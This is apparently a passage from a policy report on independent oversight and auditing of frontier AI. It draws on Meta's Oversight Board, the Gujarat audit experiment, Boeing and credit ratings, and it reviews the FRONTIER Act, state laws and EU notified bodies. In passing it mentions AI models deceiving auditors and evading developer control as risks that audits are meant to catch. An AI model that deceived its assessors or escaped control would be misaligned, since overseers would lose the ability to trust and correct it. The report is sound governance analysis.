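Meta can also ask the board for advice on a policy. In November 2025 it asked how to expand Community Notes beyond the United States. The system lets users add context to misleading posts. The board warned against using it in places such as repressive countries and conflict zones. Jahangir (2026) points out in *Oversight Board Flags Human Rights Risks in Meta's Global Community Notes Rollout* that the board did not tell Meta to halt the expansion.

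### How Meta pays for the board and who chooses its members

Meta funds the board through an independent trust, which makes it harder for the company to punish an unwelcome ruling by withholding payment. But Meta is still the trust's only contributor. Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*, written by one of the board's founding members, reports this dependence and calls it a vulnerability, but maintains that it has not compromised the board's independence. If Meta stopped contributing, the board would eventually have to find another source of money or close.

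Meta chose many of the first members, including the article's author. The board now recruits new members itself. It had 20 in July 2026, according to the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). Meta cannot dismiss them for decisions it dislikes, according to the board's co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, in *Why Don’t All Tech Companies Have Independent Oversight?*

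The board's members choose their own successors, which protects the board from Meta but could also lead them to pick people like themselves. The Just Security article argues that the board still has too many lawyers and people from North America and Europe.

### More than 200 rulings and 300 recommendations

By July 2026 the Oversight Board had issued more than 200 binding decisions and more than 300 recommendations. By the board's own count, Meta had adopted about 75% of the recommendations in whole or in part, according to board members Yoshino and Lemos in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (2026).

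Yoshino says Meta has obeyed every binding ruling. He has an interest in saying so, but an outsider can check much of this by seeing whether the post is up. The figure for recommendations is harder to check because somebody has to decide what counts as partial adoption. It also gives a small change to a notice the same weight as a change to a major policy. The board may also propose things it expects Meta to accept, so a high adoption rate could mean that the board is persuasive, cautious, or both.

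Some of the changes affected many people. Aswad and colleagues report that Meta now tells users which rule they broke when it removes a post, so that they can rewrite it or appeal. People who commit a first minor violation can complete an educational exercise instead of receiving a strike against their account. Yoshino credits the board with getting Meta to label manipulated media, after a case about an altered video of Joe Biden.

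Before joining the board, Yoshino repeatedly asked whether its decisions would be binding, because he did not want to be a "heat shield" for Meta. He now thinks its recommendations have had more effect than its rulings. In one case, the board ordered Meta to remove a post that used a picture of a curtain to encourage transgender people to kill themselves. Yoshino thinks anyone who had looked at the post properly would have removed it. The more useful question was whether Meta trained its moderators to recognise coded abuse, but the board could only make recommendations about that.

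Klonick told Frazier and colleagues that senior people at Meta who had once tried to stop the project had come to value it, partly because the board does difficult thinking for the company's policy staff. This helps explain why the board has lasted longer than the AGI panel, but it is also a reason for caution, because managers may like an overseer whose most far-reaching proposals they can refuse.

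### A policy change without the board

In January 2025 Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and relax rules that protected immigrants and LGBT people. He reportedly consulted only a handful of people at the company. A co-chair of the Oversight Board said the changes came as a surprise, according to Engadget's *Civil society groups urge Meta’s Oversight Board to resign in protest*.

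A coalition of more than 250 campaigners, fact-checkers and other groups called on the board's members to resign together, saying it had "no real power". The members stayed and promised to examine the new policies in their rulings and recommendations. The coalition's claim was too broad, since Meta was still carrying out the board's rulings on posts. The board's binding power had never covered changes to general policy, so Meta could rewrite its rules without asking the board and had not broken any promise to follow those rulings.

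### The 2026 proposals to extend the model to AI

Yoshino and Lemos want AI developers to create similar boards. They were responding to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had called for legislation and stronger industry self-governance. They agree that laws are necessary but expect legislators to move more slowly than the technology.

Yoshino and Lemos propose boards that would make binding decisions on specific questions. The company would also have to respond publicly to a board's non-binding recommendations. Members would serve fixed, staggered terms, and nobody could remove them without cause. The company could not take back a board's funding. Each board would publish its reasons and apply standards that the company could not change for its own convenience. Yoshino and Lemos contrast this openness with Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose governing agreement is not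 public.

They also cite another board member, Suzanne Nossel, who objects that the "constitution" Anthropic wrote to guide its Claude models has no enforcement mechanism and does not recognise the rights of Claude's users. An outside board could help with the first problem by ruling on whether Anthropic had followed the document, much as Meta's board applies Meta's rules. It could do little about the second unless Anthropic changed the text or let the board apply another standard, such as human rights law.

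The founding member who wrote in Just Security would change the model more. The member says that a body which responds only to individual cases, after the harm, is too slow for AI, so an AI board should be able to act on emerging risks. The member also proposes paying for oversight from an industry-wide fund. On 1 October 2026, the Oversight Board made its case directly to the people building AI in an open letter, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026).

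Other companies have had years to copy Meta's board or join it. Klonick says that TikTok and some people at YouTube considered setting up their own boards but felt that their reputations were not bad enough to require one. Yoshino asked other companies to join Meta's board, and they turned him down. He thinks that they saw the board as Meta's, worried about confidentiality and did not want to give a competitor the credit. They could also read the board's published decisions for free without joining.

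If Yoshino is right about those reasons, a board founded by one AI developer would have trouble attracting the others. He would rather have several companies pay from the start, though he does not want one board to have authority over all of them. He also fears that AI companies will not act until they face a crisis as serious as Facebook's.

### The difference between judging a post and judging a model

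Schuett's *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* uses Meta's Oversight Board as an example of an ethics board at an AI company. Meta does develop AI, but the board's binding rulings are about posts. An AI board with equivalent powers might order a developer to restore a customer's account or correct a refusal to write political satire, but it would have no vote on whether to release the model.

The board's research on AI comes closest to that kind of question. In 2026 the board asked ten models, including one of Meta's, for content such as protest materials and political satire. The models were more likely to discourage protest against governments that restrict speech, according to Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*. The board advised AI companies to disclose government requests that affect what their models say, but has no formal way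 to make them do so.

A ruling on a launch would require different evidence and expertise from a ruling on a post. Board members can read a post and consult people who know the country and language. To judge a model's safeguards against cyberattacks, they would need access to the model, the developer's test results and specialists who could run their own tests. International human rights law would also help them less. Yoshino prefers it to ethics because countries have developed it together over decades, and it includes detailed principles on speech. But it does not specify how often testers may get past a model's refusals before the safeguards count as inadequate.

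Cases would also have to reach the board differently. A user whose post disappears usually knows about it and can complain, but the people a dangerous model may harm do not know when a developer has wrongly cleared it. An AI board would therefore need the power to review a launch without waiting for a complaint. This would be more manageable than it is for Meta's board, because a developer's model launches are far rarer than Meta's decisions about posts. But the board would have to work fast. If Ashdown's launch is two weeks away, a ruling that takes three months is useful only if the launch has to wait for it.

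Mistakes would also be harder to reverse, because nobody can undo the harm from a wrongly cleared model the way Meta can restore a post it wrongly removed.

Meta's record of compliance is encouraging, but most of the rulings probably required little sacrifice. According to Yoshino, many of them corrected mistakes that Meta had missed. The Hun Sen ruling was riskier for Meta, which could have lost its business in Cambodia. If a board blocked a flagship model, the developer could lose billions of dollars and its lead over competitors, and there is no public example of an AI company obeying an outside board with that much at stake.

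## Does it matter who picks and pays the assessor?

An AI board modelled on Meta's would need specialists to test the models it ruled on. Today such specialists usually work under a contract with the developer, which can choose someone else next time. The best evidence on whether this arrangement changes what assessors report comes from audits of factory pollution in India.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

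Since 1996, highly polluting factories in the state of Gujarat have had to send the regulator a yearly environmental audit from an auditor they hire and pay. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes several safeguards the system already had. Auditors needed a certificate from the regulator, had to renew it every two years, and could lose it for a false report. No audit firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row.

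The low price of audits was a sign that the safeguards were not working. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

The researchers and the regulator ran an experiment on 473 factories in 2009 and 2010. They left 240 under the old system and changed four things for the other 233, which they had chosen at random:

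- **Assignment:** the researchers picked each factory's auditor at random, and the factory had to accept the choice.
- **Payment:** auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- **Re-checks:** engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically within a couple of weeks.
- **Pay for accuracy:** in the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

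Late in the second year, the colleges also re-checked some factories under the old system, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with independent readings in both groups.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the re-checks found that 59% exceeded it. Most of the auditors' figures fell just below the limit, where they were unlikely to raise suspicion. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal. The new system cut such false reports by about 80%.

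Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution where the new rules applied. The improvement therefore did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. This is strong evidence that a structural conflict of interest can change what an assessor reports.

Average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the factories under the new system about six months after the last audits (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The reduction was mostly in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance. The size of the effect is uncertain, because it shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the most extreme readings are capped.

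The share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose, because the dirtiest factories made most of the cuts. They were the most likely to be punished if a report was honest. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where readings were less than 50% over the limit. An honest assessment of an AI model may likewise change little unless the developer faces consequences for failing it.

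### Why the trial cannot credit a single change

Every factory in the new system got all the changes at once, because 473 factories were too few to test each change separately. The changes also depended on one another. If nobody re-checked the readings, an assigned auditor could take a bribe, and a better-paid one could go on inventing readings. If factories still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in work, whoever paid the fee.

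Two findings hint at the separate effects of the changes. Reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began. But pay for accuracy began at all the new-system factories at once, so there was no comparison group that year with only the other three changes, and something else may have caused the jump. Auditors also became more accurate at old-system factories after a recent re-check there, which tentatively suggests that re-checks help by themselves.

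The trial therefore supports changing who picks and pays the assessor together with checking the assessor's work. It offers much less support for an AI scheme that collects developers' money in a common fund but lets each developer choose its assessor.

It also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that auditors and re-checkers might eventually collude. A larger difficulty for AI is that the re-checks relied on repeatable measurements. A second team could re-check how often testers got past a model's refusals, but if two honest teams disagreed about whether the safeguards were adequate, nobody could say which was accurate. Paying for accuracy might then just reward assessors for agreeing with each other.

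### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both times, a faulty sensor reading led flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft as safe, but it had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees. These employees acted for the regulator while Boeing selected and paid them.

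The majority staff of the House transportation committee published the most detailed official inquiry in September 2020. They found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS malfunction in a simulator, and had considered the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about this, but nobody told the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents in this role reported undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

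The inquiry found that the pressure existed and that important information did not reach the regulator. It could not show that independent assessors would have prevented the crashes, because outsiders had not certified any comparable aircraft. The staff also found that FAA managers had sometimes sided with Boeing against the agency's own specialists. Those managers were public employees, so a public salary does not guarantee independence either.

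Brundage and colleagues treat the crashes as a warning against letting companies certify themselves. The lesson is reasonable, but it comes from one failure, and the inquiry did not measure how much delegation contributed to the crashes.

Other comparisons between industries have a similar weakness. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, studied nine American auditing regimes and found that public bodies are more involved where the risks are severe and uncertain and the information is sensitive. They recommend that public bodies be directly involved in safety-critical tests of AI models, while private firms handle most audits of governance and security. But they did not measure how well any of the nine regimes worked. The aviation regime, which they class as having heavy public involvement at every stage, approved the 737 MAX.

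In December 2020 Congress let the FAA keep delegating certification work to manufacturers, but required it to approve the individuals they choose to do it. Boeing still pays the ones it chooses. Crashes are so rare that it may take many years to tell from the accident record whether this change was enough. The same would be true of a reform meant to prevent an AI catastrophe.

### Credit ratings paid for by the seller

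A company that sells bonds usually pays an agency to rate how likely the company is to repay them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, these agencies gave their highest rating to many mortgage investments that later failed. The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded in 2011 that the agencies had played an essential part in the crisis. It blamed pressure from the firms that paid for ratings, but also faulty computer models, competition for market share, too few staff and weak public oversight. With so many causes, we cannot tell from the crisis how much damage the payment arrangement did.

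Comparing ratings of the same bonds gives a better test. The rating agency Moody's began charging the sellers of bonds in 1970, while its rival Standard & Poor's charged investors until 1974. The accounting researchers Jiang, Stanford and Xie reported in 2012 that Moody's ratings were higher on average than Standard & Poor's while only Moody's charged the sellers, and that the difference disappeared after Standard & Poor's switched.

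Duflo and colleagues describe two other studies of rating agencies. Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by sellers with one paid by investors, and found that their ratings differed more when the seller-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Griffin and Tang compared two teams within a single agency that rated bundles of debt. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the team closer to the business side, and the difference between the two teams' assessments predicted later downgrades.

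These studies suggest that payment by the seller probably raises ratings. However, none assigned the payment arrangement at random, and a gap between two agencies' ratings does not by itself show which agency was right. Griffin and Tang's result comes closest to showing that the commercial side was less accurate. It also suggests that separating assessors from sales staff can help even within one organisation, as Justice Breyer thought it might for insurers in *Glenn*.

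### How AI assessors depend on developers

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on safety evaluations of the most advanced AI. METR had between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which specialises in deceptive behaviour by models, had about 15 to 20. The UK government's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff. With so few teams, a random draw might have only one or two candidates for a specialised test, such as one of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

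Some assessors already refuse developers' money. METR says it is funded by donations. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes AI auditing and employs Brundage, took no payment for its audit of Google DeepMind and refuses cash from leading AI companies and their executives, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

But an assessor that refuses money still needs access to the models. Companies give METR this access and also let it use their models for free in its research. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers mostly take part voluntarily and can decline to work with an assessor again, which may discourage assessors from publishing unwelcome findings. Gujarat's factories, by contrast, had to accept the auditor assigned to them.

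Personal conflicts of interest are common too. Many experts on advanced AI own shares in the companies that build it, often because they used to work there, and shares in a private company can be hard to sell quickly. Assessors that excluded all of these people might not have enough qualified staff.

Under a White House accord released on 29 September 2026, AI developers are to have outside auditors or evaluators check their safety controls. According to Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, the accord does not define independence or specify who is qualified or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai warns that a developer could hire the firm that helped design its controls, or agree on a scope that leaves out the main risks. The gap she describes is real, though her own company sells accredited assessments and would benefit from stricter rules.

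### The assessors' own standard, AEF-1

Organizations that assess AI systems have begun to write rules for themselves. In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a network that includes METR and AVERI, published AEF-1, "Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations". Transluce, the nonprofit research lab that founded and chairs the forum, describes AEF-1 on its *Governance* page as a standard and checklist.

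According to Brundage and colleagues, AEF-1 requires assessors to disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer. They also cite AEF-1 in support of the rules that payment should not depend on the result and that assessors should choose their own methods instead of merely confirming the developer's tests.

The payment rule prevents the crudest problem, a bonus for a favourable report. But an auditor paid the same fee for any result could still lose next year's work for reporting the truth, as in Gujarat. Disclosure would let readers see that risk but would not remove it.

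In September 2026 the forum published an open letter, signed by more than 200 people, asking all leading AI companies to let independent evaluators work inside them. Working inside a company would give evaluators a better view of how it makes decisions. Like Boeing's delegated employees, they would also be in daily contact with the people they assess. If someone else paid them, though, they would not depend on the developer for a salary.

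### The safeguards in *Frontier AI Auditing*

Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels", which indicate how much confidence an audit justifies. Each higher level has stricter rules on independence.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor relies on | Independence rules | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months | Tests of one system, and largely the developer's word about the rest | Standard disclosure of conflicts | $300,000–$600,000 |
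| 2: moderate | Months | Mainly direct evidence, including internal records and staff interviews | Cooling-off periods, varied sources of income, disclosed contract terms | $1 million or more |
| 3: high | Several years | Full access to models and authority to examine any decision | Payment from someone other than the developer | Several million dollars a year |
| 4: very high | Continuous | Checks designed to catch deliberate deception | Several independently selected teams, probably with government involvement | Several million dollars a year |

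They recommend level 1 as the minimum for advanced AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought that level 3 would be very difficult in early 2026 and that level 4 was not yet feasible.

Under the proposed rule on shares, the lead auditor should hold no direct stake in the developer, while other team members may hold shares if they disclose them. The lead could in theory sign off work done by a conflicted subcontractor, so the lead might have to sign the findings personally. Requiring this has improved results in financial auditing.

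Cooling-off periods would apply to people moving in either direction between developers and auditors. An auditor who hopes to join a developer next year has a reason to be lenient now. The proposal sets no length for these periods. If a long period would exclude too many experts, a recent employee could do a narrow technical task for the audit without leading it.

Audit firms should also avoid relying on one client for much of their income. In other industries, the warning threshold is often 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. There are so few leading AI developers that a specialist firm could easily exceed this, and Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher threshold. However, a higher threshold would allow more of the dependence the rule is meant to prevent.

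### Which safeguards have evidence behind them?

The Gujarat trial tested independent assignment, payment from a common pool, re-checks and pay for accuracy only as a package. The credit-rating studies separately support the concern about payment. Nobody has run a comparable trial on AI assessors, so applying even these safeguards to AI rests partly on analogy.

Time limits and certification look like weaker safeguards. Gujarat had both under the old system, and false reports were still common. A three-year limit does little if the next auditor also needs the factory's approval. The two measures were clearly not enough, though reports might have been even worse without them. The trial kept both, so it did not test this.

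Disclosure has a similar weakness. The regulator in Gujarat knew that factories paid their auditors, and it mostly ignored the reports because it did not trust them. Disclosure can stop people from relying on a bad assessment, but it does not provide a better one. The case for limits on shareholdings and cooling-off periods rests mainly on practice in finance and other industries. Both are sensible precautions against personal conflicts, but neither would help an assessor whose organisation needs the developer's goodwill.

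The order of the assurance levels is therefore a problem, because disclosure and cooling-off periods come first, while payment by someone else, which has better evidence, becomes mandatory only at level 3. Brundage and colleagues do call for urgent research into other ways to pay, with progress by the end of 2026. The options they list include insurers, a fund run by a regulator and a levy on the industry. Insurers would want accurate assessments because they pay for accidents, but they might care less about harm their policies do not cover.

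Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that developers pay into a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, would help start. A common fund would make it harder for one developer to punish an assessor by withholding payment. It would also have more contributors than the trust that pays for Meta's board. But if the developers controlled the fund together, they could still favour lenient assessors.

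Suppose Ashdown and its competitors paid into a fund, and an administrator they did not control drew each company's assessor from an approved list. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, so each assessor might serve for several years. A second team would repeat a random fifth of the tests. Ashdown could no longer replace an assessor for finding its safeguards inadequate. It could still delay access to its model or provide an incomplete version, so the administrator would need the power to make Ashdown cooperate.

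## What would laws on outside verifiers make binding?

Only a law could give a fund's administrator power over a developer without the developer's consent. American legislators have mostly considered a different arrangement, in which the government licenses private assessors and developers hire them. Most of the bills call these assessors independent verification organizations (IVOs).

AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay republished by the Institute for Law and AI, traces the idea to Gillian Hadfield and Dean Ball. Hadfield proposed "regulatory markets", in which developers pay government-licensed private regulators. Ball argued for a similar system, which he compared to bank supervision, and the nonprofit Fathom turned his version into model legislation. Supporters argue that legislators understand AI less well than the companies do, and that competing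 verifiers could update their methods faster than a legislature could update its rules.

### Findings that constrain a developer and findings that protect it

If the law forbids selling a product without a certificate, a verifier's refusal keeps the product off the market. If the law instead protects certified developers from legal claims after someone gets hurt, a certificate is worth money, but a developer that fails to get one can still release its model.

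A scheme that only protects developers therefore gives great force to a favourable finding and very little to an adverse one. Its liability shield would also bind injured people to the finding of a verifier they had never heard of and that the developer had probably chosen. In *Jones v Sherwood*, by contrast, the sellers had to accept the accountants' figure because they had agreed to do so. A legislature can bind victims without their consent, but it then needs some other justification.

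### The FRONTIER Act's annual audit

The most detailed U.S. proposal is the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026). It covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and places heavier duties on bigger companies. A "large" developer is one that, over the previous three years, had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

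Every large developer would have to publish a safety framework and comply with it. Once a year it would hire an outside auditor to report on whether it had substantially complied. The auditor would need relevant experience but no government licence. The developer would choose and pay the auditor, but neither could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee could not depend on the result. The developer would then publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

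The bill makes compliance with the framework a legal duty, so an auditor's report of a serious breach would give the US Attorney General evidence for a lawsuit. The auditor could not order the developer to do anything, but a court could order it to comply and impose a penalty of up to $1 million a day for each violation. The judge would decide whether there had been a breach, so the developer could still argue that the auditor had misread the framework.

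The audit's main weakness is that the developer writes the framework. A federal official would set minimum requirements, but a company could relax any promise that went beyond them if it published a justification within 30 days of a significant change. A developer that broke a strict promise one year could delete it and pass the next audit without changing its behavior.

### What the licensed verifiers would judge

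Very large developers would also have to retain an IVO. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would license these organizations. An IVO would judge whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards were good enough, including for models the developer used only internally.

Under the bill, a model's safeguards are good enough if they ensure that its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large both are. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve certain kinds of conduct, such as giving help with a weapon that is not publicly available, or evading the developer's control.

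This definition could require technical assessors to judge claims outside their expertise. Suppose a model has a one in 1,000 chance of causing an accident that kills 10,000 people, an expected loss of ten lives. The developer could reply that the model will save far more than ten lives by speeding up medical research. That reply is relevant under the bill, so an IVO whose staff are experts in cyberattacks would have to assess it.

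The IVO would have access to unredacted records, staff and systems. At least every six months, it would send a report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not suppress an unfavourable one. If new information undermined an earlier favourable finding, the IVO would have seven days to report it.

### Does an adverse assessment oblige the developer to act?

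Section 5 of the bill requires a developer to respond to an adverse assessment, but no clause requires it to carry out the IVO's recommendations. Suppose Ashdown, a very large developer, is 14 days from a launch when its IVO reports that its safeguards are inadequate. The bill would give Ashdown 14 days, until launch day, to describe in writing what it has done, or intends to do, about the recommended corrections.

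The IVO would then have seven days to give its opinion on whether Ashdown's plans were adequate. Ashdown would have to send that opinion to the Under Secretary within 30 days of receiving the original report, and publish a redacted copy of the report by the same deadline. Ashdown could launch on schedule without breaching section 5, and the Under Secretary might not see the IVO's opinion until 16 days after the launch.

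The penalties follow the same pattern. A developer could pay up to $1 million a day for failing to retain an IVO, refusing it access, missing a report or seriously misleading the Under Secretary. The list does not include rejecting a recommendation. Ashdown could therefore be penalized for falsely promising a correction, but apparently not for replying that it planned none.

A few phrases in the FRONTIER Act suggest otherwise. Section 5 mentions "corrective action obligations" but creates none that require a developer to fix its safeguards. Section 3 requires the Under Secretary to make rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license". That phrase appears in a list of rules about IVOs, and only an IVO has a licence to lose, so it more naturally refers to correcting verifiers than developers. An Under Secretary who used it to make a developer strengthen its safeguards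 would probably face a lawsuit.

A developer could take on the missing duty voluntarily by promising in its published framework not to release a model until the IVO found the safeguards adequate. The bill would separately require the developer to comply with its framework, so the promise would be enforceable, but only while the developer kept it in the framework.

### Referral of an imminent risk within 72 hours

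If an IVO determined that a model's inadequate safeguards posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", it would have to refer the matter within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who could issue an emergency order suspending or restricting the model. The referral would not bind anyone. The Secretary would have to reach a separate conclusion about the risk and could decide to do nothing.

Whether a company is referred depends largely on how "imminent" is read. Fathom (2026) supports the bill but wants the government to be able to make companies close gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". If the word has its ordinary meaning, Ashdown could sell a poorly protected model for months without triggering a referral, because no particular attack was about to happen.

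The bill's definition may be broader than that. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk need only be foreseeable and material. Under a literal reading, a model on sale today that could foreseeably help someone build a biological weapon poses a present risk, even if nobody is yet trying to build one. An IVO would then have to refer most serious failures. A court might reject this reading because it makes the word "imminent" almost redundant. An IVO that was unsure would still have some reason to refer the case, since it could lose its licence for failing to meet its obligations under section 5.

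### Where the bill stands

The FRONTIER Act is still a bill. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with four co-sponsors. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that it went to two House committees the same day. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that in September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and said a combined AI bill could be ready for a full House vote in December.

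After the Democrats won the November elections, Trahan began changing the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may advance it without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. Her outline of 19 November would let federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). This would fill the gap in section 5, though the official, not the IVO, would make the binding decision.

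Trahan had not released the bill's full text by 29 November. If the bill does not pass before the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Two of the three speakers at a Washington panel on 1 December did not expect a comprehensive federal AI law within a year, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

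### Connecticut, California and Illinois

Connecticut already has a law on IVOs, as part of a broad AI law that its governor signed in 2026 after a technology trade group asked him to veto it. The law sets up a multi-year pilot in which the state's consumer protection department may approve up to five IVOs. A developer that obtains verification can use it as evidence in a private lawsuit but not in a state enforcement case.

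Suppose criminals use Ashdown's model to shut down a hospital's computers, and the hospital sues Ashdown for negligence. In Connecticut, Ashdown could show the court its verification as evidence that it had taken reasonable care. The hospital could reply that the verifier had tested an older version or had never seen the worst results, and the court would weigh both arguments. If the state sued instead, Ashdown could not rely on the verification. This stops a developer from arguing that the state had in effect approved the model by approving the verifier.

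California's SB 813 would have gone further in protecting developers. According to AI Frontiers, a developer that met the standards of a private organization accredited by the state attorney general would have gained protection from claims for compensation. That could have prevented the hospital from recovering its losses, however good its evidence. The bill, which Fathom backed, failed in the 2026 session, but similar bills are likely to follow.

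In both states, a developer that failed verification would lose an advantage in court but could still release its model. A developer that expected to fail might never apply. The verifiers would then mostly see the more careful companies, and the government would learn little about the others.

Illinois's SB 315 requires developers of the most advanced models to have an annual independent audit of their compliance with the state's safeguards from 2028. Broadband Breakfast describes Illinois as the first state to require this. Such an audit constrains a developer indirectly, by giving the state evidence that the developer has broken a rule. OpenAI and Anthropic both took part in the negotiations over the law, so they may find it easier to accept, but they also had a chance to soften the requirements.

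Other states are still deciding. Virginia has told a state commission to study IVOs. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, said at the December panel that legislators there are considering whether to require audits and what to do about companies that select and pay their own auditors. Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group that opposed Connecticut's law, replied that legislators must first define what an audit would measure. His group represents technology companies and has an interest in delay, but he is right that an auditor cannot give a clear verdict without a defined standard.

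The FRONTIER Act could override some of these laws. As introduced, it would stop states from placing new obligations on developers over catastrophic-risk transparency, outside verification and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists Illinois's SB 315 among the laws the bill targets. Connecticut's pilot would have a better chance of surviving, because offering developers an advantage in court imposes no obligation on them. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) explains that Trahan's November outline would leave in force state laws that protect people more than the federal bill does.

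### The EU's notified bodies

The EU lets some private verifiers keep a product off the market. A notified body is an organization, often a commercial testing company, that a national authority has designated to certify products. Under the EU's AI Act, certain "high-risk" AI systems need a certificate from a notified body. The provider (the company that develops the system or puts its name on it) generally chooses the notified body and pays its fees. If the notified body refuses the certificate, the provider cannot lawfully put the system on the EU market.

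The notified body keeps some power after the sale. If a certified system stops meeting the requirements, the body must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate, depending on how serious the problem is, unless the provider fixes the problem by a deadline the body sets. The FRONTIER Act's IVOs have no such power. An IVO can recommend a correction, but the developer does not need its approval to keep selling the model.

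Most kinds of high-risk system on the Act's list of sensitive uses do not need a notified body. Providers of AI for hiring, education or credit scoring assess their own systems, and public authorities can investigate later. Biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, may need an outside certificate, but a provider that fully applies the EU's official technical standards can assess its own system instead. AI used as a safety component in a product such as a lift goes through the checks that already apply to the product, which often involve a notified body.

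The 2026 amendments delayed all of this. The high-risk rules now apply to the listed sensitive uses from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028.

Ashdown could launch a general-purpose model without a notified body, because the European Commission supervises those models directly. A notified body would be involved only if Ashdown or a customer built the model into a high-risk system that needed a certificate. The EU has therefore given private verifiers their strongest powers over lifts and face recognition rather than over the models that could help with a large cyberattack.

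### A voluntary accord and a bill for government review

The White House accord of September 2026 on outside safety checks is voluntary, and the developer chooses and pays the assessor. An adverse finding has no legal force of its own, but it could have indirect legal consequences. For example, a developer that told customers it had passed a check it had failed might break consumer protection law.

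An executive order of 2 June 2026 took a similar approach to testing by the government. It told agencies to develop a framework under which developers could give the government up to 30 days' access to an advanced model before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order stated that this did not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

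The American AI Security Act, which two members of the House introduced on 10 November, would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to certain models before releasing them. The NSA would have 30 days to examine a model for dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and could take another 30. The developer could generally release the model only if it carried out the NSA's recommendations.

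Like the FRONTIER Act, this bill refers to "recommendations", but it makes them a condition of release. The developer also would not choose the reviewer. Josh Gottheimer, a sponsor, argues that outside testing organizations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review.

However, if the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model. This would protect companies from endless delay, but an agency with too few staff could let a dangerous model through without deciding anything. If several developers submitted models in the same month, the NSA would have to choose which ones to examine properly.

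### Would the threat of losing a licence keep verifiers honest?

Apart from the NSA bill, these schemes mostly let developers choose who assesses them.

| Scheme | Who approves the assessor | Who chooses and pays | Effect of an adverse finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, annual audit | No licence needed | Developer | Evidence for a lawsuit |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO assessment | Under Secretary of Commerce | Developer | Written response; referral if the risk is imminent |
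| Connecticut pilot | State consumer protection department | Typically the developer | No verification to use in private lawsuits |
| California's SB 813 (failed) | State attorney general | Typically the developer | No shield against claims |
| EU notified body | National authority | Generally the provider | No lawful sale |
| White House accord | Not specified | Developer | None in law |

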